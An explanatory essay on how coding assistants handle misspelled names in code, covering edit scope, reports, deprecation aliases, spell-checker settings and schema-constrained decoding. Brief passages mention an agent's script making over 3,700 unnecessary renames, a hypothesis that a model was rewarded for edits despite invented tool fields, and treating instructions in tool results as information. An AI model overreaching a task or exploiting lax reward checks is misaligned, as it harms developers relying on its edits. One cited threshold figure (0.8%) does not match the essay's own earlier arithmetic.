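Suppose a developer asks an assistant to stop `record_receipt`, the function from the worked example, from crashing when a parcel has no `id`. The function also reads `parcel["recieved_at"]`. The assistant should fix the crash and copy that key exactly. It doesn't need to find out whether the key is a typo or a contract, because the lookup works and nobody asked about spelling.

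Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who wants a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but one who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. In coding, users probably want their whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices during a fix, but not necessarily fix them.

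OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is stricter about unrequested changes. OpenAI wants its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, but also to stay within a scope that the user and the assistant both understand, even when going further looks helpful. If a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the model should tell the user and seek approval. In one example, a user asks for a fix to a memory leak, and the model changes one function and describes the change. (These details come from the version of October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, and name no change to this guidance, though both revisions included small edits.)

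None of these passages discusses misspelled names, so applying them here is inference. Both companies' guidance implies that the assistant should leave `recieved_at` alone. Anthropic's reason for pointing out bugs would apply to a key that stops the program from working, but not to one that only looks wrong. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

### How much to report

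It is less clear whether the assistant should mention the spelling. If a mention takes 10 seconds to read and a useful warning saves 240 minutes (14,400 seconds), reporting saves time on average whenever the chance that the warning is useful exceeds 10 / 14,400, or about 0.07%. By that arithmetic, an assistant should report almost every odd spelling it sees.

But the arithmetic holds only if the developer reads the fiftieth report as carefully as the first. OpenAI worries that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically. Similarly, if every bug fix comes with a list of harmless misspellings, the developer will probably stop reading the list and miss a real fault when it contains one.

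A better policy is to report a misspelling when there is evidence that it causes a fault, such as when no other code or service uses the misspelled key, or when the name is about to become public. Correcting a function's name in an unreleased library may take minutes, but after the release other people's programs will call the function by its misspelled name, as happened with `SHStripMneumonic`. A misspelled key that works and has a comment explaining it needs no mention.

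### "Fix all typos in this repository"

When a user asks a coding assistant to fix spelling, it should correct comments, documentation and local variables without asking about each one. People disagree about whether it should also correct public names, such as the function `get_adress` in a released library.

The request can reasonably be read as covering public names. The developer wrote "all", and the misspelled function is the typo that the library's users see most often, so an assistant that skips every public name has arguably done only the easy part of the job. The developer can also read the changes before accepting them and undo them with Git.

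On the other hand, renaming `get_adress` breaks the programs of people who took no part in the conversation, and Git can't undo a release they have already installed. The developer may also review the changes less carefully because a batch of spelling corrections looks harmless. And someone who writes "typos" probably means mistakes that can simply be corrected, not misspellings that other software depends on.

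The case against correcting public names is stronger, at least when the request says nothing more specific. OpenAI gives an example of a misunderstood task in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In another example, a user asks the assistant to clear out unread newsletters and old promotional emails. OpenAI's preferred reply offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The equivalent for typos would be to correct whatever is safe and list the misspelled public names for the developer to decide on. Anthropic's essay example suggests the same approach, if a public name counts as part of a program's content and not its polish.

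For a typical project, the results might look like this:

| Spelling | What the check found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "recieve" in the installation guide | Only people read it | Correct |
| The local variable `adress` | One function uses it | Correct |
| `get_adress` in a released library | Other projects may call it | Leave, and list it |
| The key `recieved_at` | The courier's replies contain it | Leave, and list it with the reason |
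| `get_custmer`, added this morning | Nobody has released it, and all its callers are in the project | Correct everywhere |

The list matters here, although it would be a distraction in an unrelated bug fix. Without it, a developer who asked for all typos to be fixed and still sees `recieved_at` will assume the assistant missed it, and may correct it by hand.

The assistant should ask one question about the whole list rather than one for each name. It should make the safe corrections first, so that if it is working overnight it doesn't sit idle until morning. If the developer replies that they want `get_adress` renamed, the assistant should do it. Anthropic wants Claude to voice a concern in such cases but respect the user's decision. Claude could also suggest an alias, a second accepted name that keeps existing programs working. If the original request was "fix the typos, including public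 names, for version 2", the assistant doesn't need to ask.

### A misspelled name in the prompt

Users also make typing mistakes. Suppose one writes, "Add a check that `recieved_at` isn't empty." The assistant can usually work out what they meant from the project:

| Names in the project | Response |
|---|---|
| Only `recieved_at` | Use it, since the user probably copied it |
| Only `received_at` | Use `received_at` and mention the difference |
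| Both | Use the one that belongs to the data in question, and ask if the request doesn't show which data that is |
| Neither | Ask before creating anything that will store or send the name |

OpenAI mentions users who seem to have mistyped or misremembered something, and tells its models to lean towards asking before any action that could cause significant problems. It also tells them to avoid trivial questions. Together, these instructions suggest that the assistant shouldn't ask about the second row. Changing one line that the user will review carries little risk, and a sentence in the reply is enough for the user to notice a wrong guess.

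In the last row, the user wants a new database column called `recieved_at`. This is the easiest time to correct the name, because no data or queries use it yet. But the column may have to match a file from a supplier, which only the user would know. The assistant could ask, "Should the column be `received_at`, or does another system need `recieved_at`?" If nobody is there to answer, it can write the migration without running it and put the question at the top of its report.

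Users can also wrongly correct a name themselves. If the user asks for `received_at` but the courier's replies contain `recieved_at`, code that follows the prompt exactly won't find the field. The assistant should use the courier's spelling and explain why, since the user doesn't control what the courier sends. But the user may know something that the project doesn't show, such as that the courier will correct the field on Monday, so if they repeat the instruction after hearing the reason, the assistant should follow it.

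### New code that calls a misspelled interface

New code has to use the misspelling wherever it calls the interface. Beyond that point, the programmer can choose. The code can keep the misspelling in its own variables and fields, or confine it to the boundary and use the standard word inside:

```python
def read_parcel(reply):
    return Parcel(
        id=reply["id"],
        received_at=reply["recieved_at"],  # sic: the courier's API uses this name
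    )
```

The rest of the shop's program uses `parcel.received_at`. If the courier ever corrects its field, the shop only has to change one line. Keeping the misspelled key in one place also gives an assistant fewer chances to correct it by mistake, because the assistant has to write it only once.

Keeping one spelling throughout has advantages too. A search for `recieved_at` then finds every line that handles the courier's date, whereas with two spellings a developer has to know that both exist. Two spellings also require a translation step, which could contain mistakes, and a colleague who sees both on one line may "correct" the wrong one. Experienced developers have made both choices. JavaScript uses the correct spelling in `document.referrer`, but Go's early web library used the header's misspelling for its own field.

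It can also be hard to tell which names are internal. The `referrer` field in the new log parser looked internal, but dashboards and reports depended on its name. Some tools turn internal names into external ones. Python's `asdict` function, for instance, turns a data class such as `Parcel` into a dictionary with the same field names. If the shop sends that dictionary back to the courier, it will contain `received_at`, which the courier doesn't recognise, so the program needs to translate the name back before sending the data.

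For new code, confinement is still the better default, mainly because the shop may later publish a service of its own. If that service uses `recieved_at`, customers will write programs that depend on the misspelling, and the shop will be stuck with it even if the courier corrects the original. A short script that reads one reply and exits gains little from a translation step. In an existing project that uses `recieved_at` everywhere, the assistant should normally use it too, since one new file with a different convention would make the code harder to follow. Anthropic asks Claude to respect unstated preferences, such as the programming language already in use, and a project's naming habits seem to be the same kind of preference.

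### When the misspelling is the bug

An assistant that has learned about `Referer` could become too cautious and preserve every misspelling it finds. Suppose a shop's program contains this:

```python
if order["status"] == "shiped":
    send_tracking_email(order)
```

The only code that sets the status writes `"shipped"`, so the comparison with `"shiped"` is never true. No customer gets a tracking email, and no error appears. A false correction causes the same silent failure, but here the original spelling is at fault. If the assistant assumes that other code depends on `"shiped"`, the bug stays. Adding "sic" makes things worse, because the next developer will think somebody checked the spelling.

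A misspelled name is part of a contract only if something else uses the same spelling, as the courier's reply does with `recieved_at`. A search of the code and the stored orders finds no other use of `"shiped"`. If an outside service could also set the status, the assistant has to check there too, or report that it couldn't.

The benefit of a correction is also larger here. The earlier threshold of 0.8% was based on a typo correction that saves readers 2 minutes. If the misspelling has disabled a feature and correcting it saves 240 minutes, as much time as a broken contract would waste, the threshold rises to 240 / 480, or 50%.

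If the developer asked why customers get no tracking emails, the assistant can correct `"shiped"` without separate permission, because that is the task. If the request was to fix typos, it should make the correction and mention that code that has never run will now start running. If the request was about something else, it should report the bug. The effect matters because, if the program goes through all past orders, the first run after the correction could email every customer the shop has ever had.

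A rule that assistants should never change an odd name unless told to works well during unrelated edits, where leaving a name alone rarely does much harm. The rule is easy to follow and check, and it guards against false corrections, which can damage other people's software without anyone noticing. But when the developer has asked for typo corrections or is looking for a bug, the rule would stop the assistant from doing the job. Anthropic accepts that clear rules make sense when errors are severe enough, but generally prefers judgment because rules don't anticipate every situation. It also thinks excessive caution has real downsides and isn't a safe default.

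### Wording for reports and comments

A one-sentence report should give the name, what the assistant did and the evidence:

> I left `recieved_at` unchanged because the courier's API uses that spelling.

If the assistant couldn't check, it should admit that and not present a guess as a finding:

> I left `recieved_at` unchanged because I couldn't check which spelling the courier's API uses.

For a likely bug, the consequence is more useful than a remark about spelling:

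> Customers get no tracking emails because the code checks for `"shiped"`, but orders are marked `"shipped"`; I haven't changed this.

"Possible typo in `recieved_at`" is a poor report. It gives no evidence and invites the developer to make the false correction.

A comment beside the name can be shorter, since the reader can already see the spelling:

```python
reply["recieved_at"]  # sic: the courier's API uses this name
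```

It is worth saying in a "sic" comment why the misspelling is kept, because a bare "sic" can go out of date unnoticed. The comment belongs only beside a name whose spelling somebody has confirmed. An assistant should add it when writing new code or correcting typos, but not during an unrelated bug fix, where it would be an unrequested change.

A comment that names the courier's API is more useful than "DO NOT CHANGE", both to people and to coding assistants. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not as commands. OpenAI gives such text no authority by default, although it clarified in October 2025 that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority. An assistant that follows this guidance might therefore not obey a bare order in a source file, but it can use the mention of the API as evidence, whatever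 authority the comment has.

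## How to correct a misspelled interface without breaking its users

Whoever controls a misspelled interface can correct it without breaking other people's programs by adding the standard spelling as an alias and keeping the old name working while users switch to the new one. A library's developers can do this for their own function `get_adress`, but a shop can't do it for a field that its courier controls.

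The procedure has seven steps:

1. Check that nothing else uses the correct spelling, then add it as a second name.
2. Accept both names in incoming data.
3. Decide which name to write in outgoing data.
4. Move the known users to the new name.
5. Measure how many users still depend on the old one.
6. Announce a date for removing it.
7. Remove it on that date, or decide to keep it for good.

The order of the changes matters most for data. If one program starts writing `delivery_address` while another still reads only `delivery_adress`, the second program loses the address. Every program that reads the field therefore has to accept both names before any program starts writing the new one.

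### A function

For a function, the old name can be a small wrapper around the new one:

```python
import warnings

def get_address(customer):
    return f"{customer.street}, {customer.town}"

def get_adress(customer):  # sic: released in version 1.0
    warnings.warn(
        "get_adress is now get_address; version 3.0 will remove the old name",
        DeprecationWarning,
        stacklevel=2,
    )
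    return get_address(customer)
```

The old function is now deprecated, meaning it still works but its developers advise against using it. The warning gives the new name and the version that will remove the old one, and `stacklevel=2` makes Python point to the user's line instead of the library's. By default, Python shows this kind of warning only when the call is in the script that someone runs directly. If the call is inside another library, most people won't see the warning before the old name is removed.

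An alias can also fail silently if users have overridden the misspelled method in their own classes. Suppose a shop's `BusinessCustomer` class has its own `get_adress`, which adds the company's name. If the library's label printer switches to `get_address`, it will skip the shop's version and print labels without the company's name. The library can avoid this by calling `get_adress` internally until it removes the old name, with the warning turned off for its own calls.

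Developers who decide that an alias isn't worth the trouble can at least announce the break. *Fix typo found by codespell*, a correction prompted by a spelling checker for source code, is labelled "API breaking change" in its title.

### A JSON field

Suppose that shops send orders to a courier's service as JSON, with the customer's address in a field called `delivery_adress`. The courier wants to correct the name, so its service has to accept both:

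```python
OLD, NEW = "delivery_adress", "delivery_address"  # sic: shops still send OLD

def read_address(order):
    if OLD in order and NEW in order and order[OLD] != order[NEW]:
        raise ValueError(f"{OLD} and {NEW} have different values")
    return order[OLD] if OLD in order else order[NEW]
```

If an order has neither field, the last line raises an error that uses the correct spelling, so a new customer's developers won't learn the old one from it.

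For a new order with two different addresses, an error is the right response, because the service can't tell which one the shop meant. Changes to an existing order are harder. Suppose that the service's replies contain both fields during the changeover, and a customer uses an old phone app to change the address:

1. The service sends the order to the app, with `4 Mill Lane` under both names.
2. The app shows `delivery_adress`, the only name it knows, and the customer changes it to `9 Station Road`.
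3. The app sends the whole order back, including the field it doesn't recognise, which still contains `4 Mill Lane`.

If the service always preferred the correctly spelled field, the parcel would go to the old address. If it always raised an error, nobody with the old app could change an address. The service can usually avoid both problems by comparing the two values with the address it has saved:

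| Saved address | `delivery_address` | `delivery_adress` | What the service should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Mill Lane | 4 Mill Lane | 9 Station Road | Use 9 Station Road |
| 4 Mill Lane | 9 Station Road | 4 Mill Lane | Use 9 Station Road |
| 4 Mill Lane | 9 Station Road | 2 Hill Street | Raise an error |

This comparison can still go wrong if two people edit the same order at once, because the saved address may have changed since the app read it. A cleaner design never sends both fields to the same client. For example, the existing web address, `/v1/orders`, could keep `delivery_adress`, while a new one, `/v2/orders`, has only `delivery_address`. That takes more work, but it also protects clients that reject any field they don't recognise.

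The courier can count the clients that send the old field, but should exclude those that also send the new field with the same value, since they no longer depend on the old name. It can't see which fields a client reads from a reply. To find out, it could omit the old field from replies for an announced hour and wait for complaints, although clients that fail silently won't prompt any. A library's developers usually can't count who still uses an old name, because their functions run on other people's computers.

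### When to remove the old name

Suppose that 1,000 shops send orders to the courier, and that all of them use `delivery_adress` when the service begins to accept the new name. Twenty of them will never update their programs. Of the others that still use the old name, a quarter switch each month. After *t* months, the number of shops that still send the old field is

*n*(*t*) = 20 + 980 × 0.75^*t*.

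Suppose also that supporting both names costs 10 hours a month, and that each program the courier breaks costs 5 hours of repairs and support. Removing the old name after *t* months then costs 10*t* + 5*n*(*t*) hours altogether:

| Month | Shops still sending the old field | Share | Upkeep so far (hours) | Cost of breaking the rest (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
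| 3 | 433 | 43% | 30 | 2,165 | 2,195 |
| 6 | 194 | 19% | 60 | 970 | 1,030 |
| 12 | 51 | 5.1% | 120 | 255 | 375 |
| 17 | 27 | 2.7% | 170 | 135 | 305 |
| 24 | 21 | 2.1% | 240 | 105 | 345 |
| 36 | 20 | 2.0% | 360 | 100 | 460 |

Waiting another month takes 10 hours of upkeep and saves 5 hours for each shop that switches that month, so it is worthwhile as long as more than two shops switch. From month 17 on, fewer than two do. Breaking the 27 shops that remain then creates 135 hours of work, equal to 13.5 months of upkeep, so removal is worthwhile if the service will run for at least another 14 months.

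All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how much time upkeep takes. If the old name needs only half an hour a month, which is plausible for one short function, breaking the 20 shops that never switch would cause as much work as 200 months of upkeep, so the courier should keep the old name permanently.

The best time to remove the old field also depends on whose hours the courier counts. If it counts only the one hour it spends on each broken program, and ignores the other 4 that fall on the shops, its total is lowest when it removes the field at around month 12, while 51 shops still send it.

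The count can also be misleading. A shop that sells Christmas trees may send nothing from January to October, so a quiet month doesn't prove that nobody needs the old name. Counting shops is also better than measuring the old name's share of requests, since one busy shop that has switched can make that share look small while dozens of small shops still use the old name.

### Unicode and the web keep the old names

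Unicode corrects a misspelled character name by adding an alias, and it never removes the original name. *NameAliases-5.2.0.txt* lists corrected names for 11 characters, including U+FE18, whose official name contains `BRAKCET`. These formal aliases are part of the standard, and *NameAliases-9.0.0.txt* (2016) reserves the type "correction" for "serious problems in the character names".

Programs can then accept both names but write only one. According to UnicodeFYI's *Name Alias*, Python's `lookup` function, which finds a character by name, accepts aliases, while its `name` function returns only the official name. A programmer can therefore find U+FE18 with the correct spelling, but `name` still returns a name containing `BRAKCET`. The courier wants the opposite, but this behavior suits a standard in which the old name is permanent.

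The aliases also show why the first step is to check that the correct name isn't already in use. BabelStone Blog (2006) lists two neighbouring characters used on bank cheques. U+2448 is officially named `OCR DASH`, but its alias is `MICR ON US SYMBOL`. The actual dash is U+2449, officially named `OCR CUSTOMER ACCOUNT NUMBER`. Moving the name `OCR DASH` to U+2449 would have made existing programs produce the wrong symbol, so Unicode gave U+2449 the unused name `MICR DASH SYMBOL` as an alias. A JSON field can have the same problem. If a reply already uses `received_at` for the time when the service received the request, that name can't also replace `recieved_at`.

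The web also kept `Referer` but used the standard spelling for most later features. *For the sake of consistency, should the misspelling not be preserved* (2009), from the web standards consortium W3C, contains a reader's December 2009 request for HTML to accept `noreferer` as well as `noreferrer`. Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML specification, refused. He had first tried using the misspelling everywhere, and it had been "highly unpopular amongst pretty much everyone but me". He also thought accepting both spellings would cause complications that only a big gain could justify.

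Hickson's objection is strong for a new name. The alias would have helped people who remembered the wrong spelling, but every program that looks for the keyword would have had to recognize both spellings. An alias for an old name has a much larger benefit because it keeps existing programs running. When W3C later added a header with the standard spelling, it addressed the confusion more simply, with a note in *Referrer Policy* (2017) that the new header doesn't share the misspelling of `Referer`.

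### Two attempts to retire a name

The developers of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, corrected a misspelled surname in the function name `calinski_harabaz_score`. The function measures how well a program has divided data into groups, using a method that Calinski and Harabasz published in 1974. The documentation for version 0.18 spelled the surname correctly in its references, directly below the misspelled function name.

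The developers added `calinski_harabasz_score` and deprecated the old name. In version 0.21, the warning in scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.calinski_harabaz_score* gave the new name and said that version 0.23 would remove the old one. Version 0.22.2 still had the old function, with the same warning. Later documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.calinski_harabasz_score*, uses the corrected name. The old name was a good candidate for removal because a user who missed the warnings would get an error naming the missing function and could fix the call by adding one letter.

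Setuptools, which builds Python packages, had more trouble. Its settings file, `setup.cfg`, once accepted names with either dashes or underscores, such as `description-file` and `description_file`. Removing the dashed names posed the same problem as correcting a misspelling. Setuptools began warning about them in 2021 and rejected them in version 78.0.0, in March 2025.

Many packages then failed to install, especially older or unmaintained ones, as reported in Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Setuptools 78.0.1 breaking package installation* (2025). Version 78.0.2 postponed the removal. According to the changelog reproduced in Safety's *Setuptools*, packages with the old settings should migrate before 2026.

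Four years of warnings had not been enough, because a warning about `setup.cfg` appears when somebody builds the package, and if the package has no maintainer, nobody acts on it. Even when a maintainer corrects the file, earlier releases still contain the old names. Waiting longer does little to reduce the number of these packages, which are like the 20 shops that never switch.

Active projects were also slow to switch. Kajinami (2025), in *setup.cfg*, did not replace the dashes in a plugin for the cloud software OpenStack until 20 December 2025, nine months after the failed removal. In another OpenStack project, liyou01 (2022), in *setup.cfg*, set out to replace the dashes but left `description-file` two lines above `author_email`. A project can therefore appear to have switched to the new names while it still depends on an old one.

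After the reversal, jamesliu4c argued in *Consider accepting* that setuptools should permanently accept both the dashed and underscored forms and drop the warning, since removing the dashed form would risk breaking packages again. That seems right if supporting both only requires converting a dash to an underscore, which a program can do in one line. Removal would be justified only if keeping both forms caused some larger problem.

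### What rename tools can do

Tools can automate much of the renaming inside a project. A code editor's rename command determines which definition each name refers to, so it can change `get_adress`, its calls and its imports without changing an unrelated variable that has the same spelling.

Amazon's coding assistant Kiro uses this rename command instead of editing the text directly. Kiro's *Refactoring made right* describes renaming a JavaScript function, which required updating eight references and three imports across four files. An agent that searched for the old name and edited the files one by one missed some of the updates, while the rename command made them all in one operation. This vendor account gives examples but no measurements.

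But the command only updates code in the workspace. In another of Kiro's examples, a user asks the assistant to fix a style checker's warnings about `normalizeText`, and the assistant changes the name to `normalize_text` in three files, including every import. Any outside project that imports `normalizeText` will still break. The command also can't find `"delivery_adress"` in a shop's program, because the name is a string key there and the courier doesn't have the shop's code.

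For a released function, the developers should run the rename command first and then add the old name back as an alias. If they add the alias first, the new name will already be taken when they run the command.

Language models can help find related names that a rename command would treat as separate, such as `print_adress_label`. *CoRenameAgent* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) presents a Java tool that combines a language model with the editor's rename command. A developer renames one identifier, the model suggests related changes, the developer accepts or rejects each one, and the rename command carries out the accepted ones. In ten past changes to Apache Flink, a data-processing project, developers had renamed 185 identifiers. When tested on these changes, the tool reproduced 168 of the renames, and 71% of the renames it made matched the developers'. Anthropic's Claude Code reproduced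 55, and 33% of the renames it made matched.

The tool did less well in a larger test on 1,573 recent renames from seven Java projects (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026, *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring*). It found 53% of them with a precision of 45%, while OpenAI's Codex found 73% with a precision of 28%. Only the new tool received feedback on its suggestions, from a program that stood in for the developer, so the comparison partly measures the value of that feedback. Another agent, OpenCode, ran a script that changed `doc` to `document` throughout a project and made over 3,700 unnecessary renames.

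These tests cover changes of wording, such as `JoinHint` to `QueryHint`, rather than spelling corrections, but they raise the same question about public names. In that change, made in Flink, the developer left the public method `getAllJoinHints` alone, but the tool suggested renaming it. When the developer's stand-in rejected the suggestion, the tool added a written rule to leave public methods unchanged for backward compatibility. In a test on 79 sets of renames, feedback on individual suggestions raised precision from 11% to 20%, and turning the rejections into rules raised it to 47%. Bellur and colleagues conclude that whether to rename public interfaces "cannot be inferred from code alone".

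To change code outside the project, the owner has to give users a tool to run themselves, as Go's developers did when they renamed `O_CREAT`. Such a tool would let users of `get_adress` correct all their calls with one command. It would not have helped the unmaintained packages that setuptools broke, because nobody was there to run it.

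## Instructions and tools that keep spellings intact

Nobody is going to correct `Referer`, and even a courier that plans to rename `delivery_adress` has to support the old name for months. Assistants keep editing code that uses these names. A developer can tell the assistant which spellings to keep, or use software that rejects a wrong one. The model may not follow instructions, though they are quick to write. Tools work every time, but each covers only some of the places where a name can go wrong.

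### Asking the assistant to preserve code

The easiest safeguard is to add a few words to the request. In the over-editing study, Zhu and colleagues gave models deliberately damaged Python functions and asked them to "fix and complete my function", then repeated the test with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added. They compared the two prompts across 50 settings, each a model with or without its reasoning mode. With the added words, the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in every setting. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points overall and increased in 40 settings.

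The clause's effect varied by model. With reasoning on, it reduced GPT-5.5's excess from 0.299 to 0.159, but Claude Opus 4.7 already made small edits, and its excess fell only from 0.075 to 0.059. A few models repaired fewer functions with the clause, including DeepSeek R1, whose pass rate fell from 82.0% to 78.2%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings on one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Added instruction | Repairs that passed | Average excess |
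|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

For a function of 100 tokens, the average fall of 0.064 means about six fewer unnecessary changes, any of which could have been to a string key. But a model that treats `"recieved_at"` as a bug can change that one token and still keep almost all of the original code. A more specific instruction might work better, such as "Copy string keys, header names and column names exactly, even if they look misspelled," but the study didn't test one.

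Companies that build models can also train them to make smaller edits. Zhu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. The average excess on unfamiliar kinds of bug was 0.189 when they rewarded only working repairs, and 0.050 when they also penalised unnecessary edits. With the penalty, the model's score on a separate coding test didn't fall.

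### A list of frozen names

A clause in a prompt covers one request. For names that come up repeatedly, developers can keep a list in the project's instruction file, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which many assistants read at the start of a session:

```markdown
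## Names that must stay misspelled

Copy these exactly, including in tests.

- `recieved_at`: JSON key in the courier's replies, and a column in
  our database. Our own variables use `received_at`:
  `received_at = parcel["recieved_at"]`
- `Referer`: HTTP request header. `document.referrer` and the
  `Referrer-Policy` header have a double "r".

Unless the task is to correct spelling, leave other odd names alone.
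```

Each entry in the list gives the exact spelling, where it applies and why. If an entry doesn't say where the spelling applies, the assistant might use `recieved_at` for a new variable or write `Referer-Policy` instead of `Referrer-Policy`. The reason should discourage deliberate corrections. The list may also prevent some copying errors, even if the assistant hasn't opened a file that uses the name.

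It is uncertain how reliably assistants follow such a list, and the evidence is indirect. OpenAI warned in its prompting guide for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, that the model might occasionally stop following formatting instructions during a long conversation. It recommended repeating them every three to five user messages. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* quotes this warning as a reason not to rely on prompts alone. Copying a name is a different task from formatting a reply, but an assistant could also stop following a spelling instruction during a long conversation.

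The first entry includes a line of code because an example may help the model follow the rule. In the Resisting Correction test, an example helped the largest PaLM model do so.

The list can also go out of date. If the courier corrects the spelling of its field and nobody updates the entry, the assistant may keep using a name that no longer works. Whoever changes the code that reads the field should update the list in the same commit.

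### Spell checkers made for code

An ordinary spell checker flags any word that isn't in its dictionary, including many of the names in a program. The source-code spell checkers codespell and typos instead flag only words on their lists of known misspellings, so codespell catches "adn" but not "adnasdfasdf".

codespell has several separate lists. By default it uses one for unambiguous errors and one for rare words that are probably mistakes. An optional list called "code" contains words that are normal in programs but likely to be typos elsewhere, such as `uint`. In codespell's version of that list, the correction for `referer` is `referrer`, and the correction for `creat` is `create`.

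That list is useful for checking ordinary prose. But if somebody turns it on for web or Unix code and adds the option `-w`, which writes corrections into the files, codespell will wrongly correct `referer` and `creat`, the two best-known cases. It doesn't automatically apply an entry that has several suggestions or a note saying why a person should check it, but the entries for these two names have one suggestion each and no note.

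In the commit *CI*, the developers of HAProxy added `referer` to the words that codespell should ignore, because it is a well-known header name. A project can do the same in a file called `.codespellrc`:

```ini
[codespell]
ignore-words-list = referer,Referer,creat
```

The list needs both forms of `referer` because codespell finds misspellings regardless of capitalization but applies an exception only to the exact form. To allow the spelling on a single line, a developer can add the comment `codespell:ignore referer`.

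The design notes for the spell checker `typos` include the requirement "Backwards compatibility might require keeping misspelled words." The tool first looks up a whole identifier. If it finds no entry, it splits the name into words and looks up each one, so `First10HTMLTokens` becomes "first", "html" and "tokens". It can therefore find `recieved` inside `recieved_at`. The README for `codespell` doesn't describe such splitting, but a developer can test a name by running `echo "recieved_at" | codespell -`.

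With the spell checker `typos`, a developer can exempt a word or a whole identifier. The settings of rust-oxhttp, a library for web requests, exempt the word `referer`, so the tool also accepts it in ordinary prose, where it would be a typo. The developers of the programming language Rust instead exempt some whole identifiers, such as the error constant `DNS_ERROR_INVAILD_VIRTUALIZATION_INSTANCE_NAME`. A comment explains that they still want to catch `INVAILD` elsewhere.

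The shop could put these exceptions in its `_typos.toml` file:

```toml
[default.extend-identifiers]
recieved_at = "recieved_at"     # the courier's JSON key
HTTP_REFERER = "HTTP_REFERER"   # Django's name for the header
HTTP_REFERRER = "HTTP_REFERER"  # catches the false correction
```

The left side is the spelling the tool might find, and the right side is the one it should accept. The first two lines are exceptions because both sides are the same. According to a comment in the settings of Skia, a graphics library, entries for identifiers are case-sensitive, so the JavaScript variable `recievedAt` would need its own line.

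The third line makes the tool flag the dictionary spelling as an error. This works only for names whose dictionary spelling has no legitimate use in the project. A similar line for `received_at` would flag the shop's correctly spelled variables.

Without such a line, a spell checker can't catch a false correction, because the wrong name is made of correctly spelled words. It can even prompt one, since many projects reject any change that fails a spell check. If nobody has added an exception for `recieved_at`, an assistant told to make all the checks pass may change it to `received_at`.

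Exceptions also apply wherever the same spelling appears. Once the shop exempts `recieved_at`, `typos` will also accept it as the name of a local variable, where the shop could safely correct it.

An existing spelling exception can help a developer decide whether a name is a simple typo or a spelling that other software depends on, especially if the exception comes with a reason. The settings for one Apache project exempt `Serializeable` under the comment "exposed to public API". An exception with no stated reason, like those for `targetting` and `publically` in Rust's settings, is weaker evidence.

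### Generated types

Many tools can turn a message's schema into code. From the courier's schema, such a tool might produce this TypeScript type:

```typescript
interface Parcel {
  id: string;
  recieved_at: string;
}
```

If an assistant then writes `parcel.received_at`, the TypeScript compiler reports that `Parcel` has no such property. A mistake that might have failed silently now produces an error before the program runs, whether the assistant changed the spelling by accident or on purpose.

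An assistant could still "correct" the type itself, so the project should regenerate the file in every build, which overwrites any such edit. A wrong schema is a bigger problem. If the type were based on the courier's inaccurate manual, the compiler would reject the name that the real replies contain. Generated types also don't protect code that handles the reply as untyped data, because the compiler doesn't know which fields that data contains.

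### Strict schema decoding

When a model sends data directly, for example to a function that the surrounding software runs for it, strict schema decoding can make a wrong field name impossible. Each time the model has given every token a probability, the software steps in:

1. It works out which tokens could continue a message that fits the schema.
2. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, which is called masking.
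3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and picks a token.

If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, each permitted token *t* gets the new probability

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), where the sum covers every token *u* in *A*.

Suppose a schema permits only the fields `id` and `recieved_at`, and the model has just written the quotation mark before a field name. It gives the token `received` a probability of 70%, `id` 0.3% and `rec` 0.1%. Neither permitted name begins with `received`, so the software masks that token. If we ignore shorter pieces such as `r`, the probabilities of `id` and `rec` rise to 75% and 25%. Once the model has written `rec`, the software permits only tokens that continue `recieved_at`, so the model can't write the dictionary spelling, however probable that spelling was before masking.

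But the most likely token is now `id`. Masking guarantees that the name is in the schema, but it may still be the wrong name for the message. If the date is optional, the model may leave it out.

Masking also does little to protect spellings in code. When an assistant writes a program, the code is usually one long text value inside a message, and the schema doesn't restrict what that text contains. The assistant can follow the schema and still write `parcel["received_at"]`. A schema can, however, restrict a value to a fixed list, such as `canceled` and `paid`.

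In *Better Models* (July 2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher described a case where strict decoding overrode a model's habits. Pi, a coding agent, has a tool that replaces text in files. Each replacement should have two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 usually filled in both correctly, but sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`. Pi rejected these edits and asked the model to try again. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same fault, but Anthropic's older models didn't.

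Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when Ronacher continued a recorded session from one user, but a fresh request to edit a file didn't reproduce the fault. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the session halved the failure rate, and turning on strict mode eliminated the fault in his runs.

Ronacher's main hypothesis is that Anthropic trained the newer models with its own coding assistant, Claude Code, or something like it. He examined Claude Code's program and found that it accepts some alternative field names and silently discards fields it doesn't recognise. A model trained with it could invent fields and still be rewarded for a successful edit. He couldn't see how Anthropic trained the models, so this is a guess.

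In the faulty calls that Ronacher inspected, the model had copied the text byte for byte. The case therefore shows a strong prior about which fields an edit should have, not a tendency to correct spelling.

Software that discards unknown fields can hide a wrongly corrected name. If a tool has an optional field called `recieved_at` and the model sends `received_at`, the software discards the date without an error.

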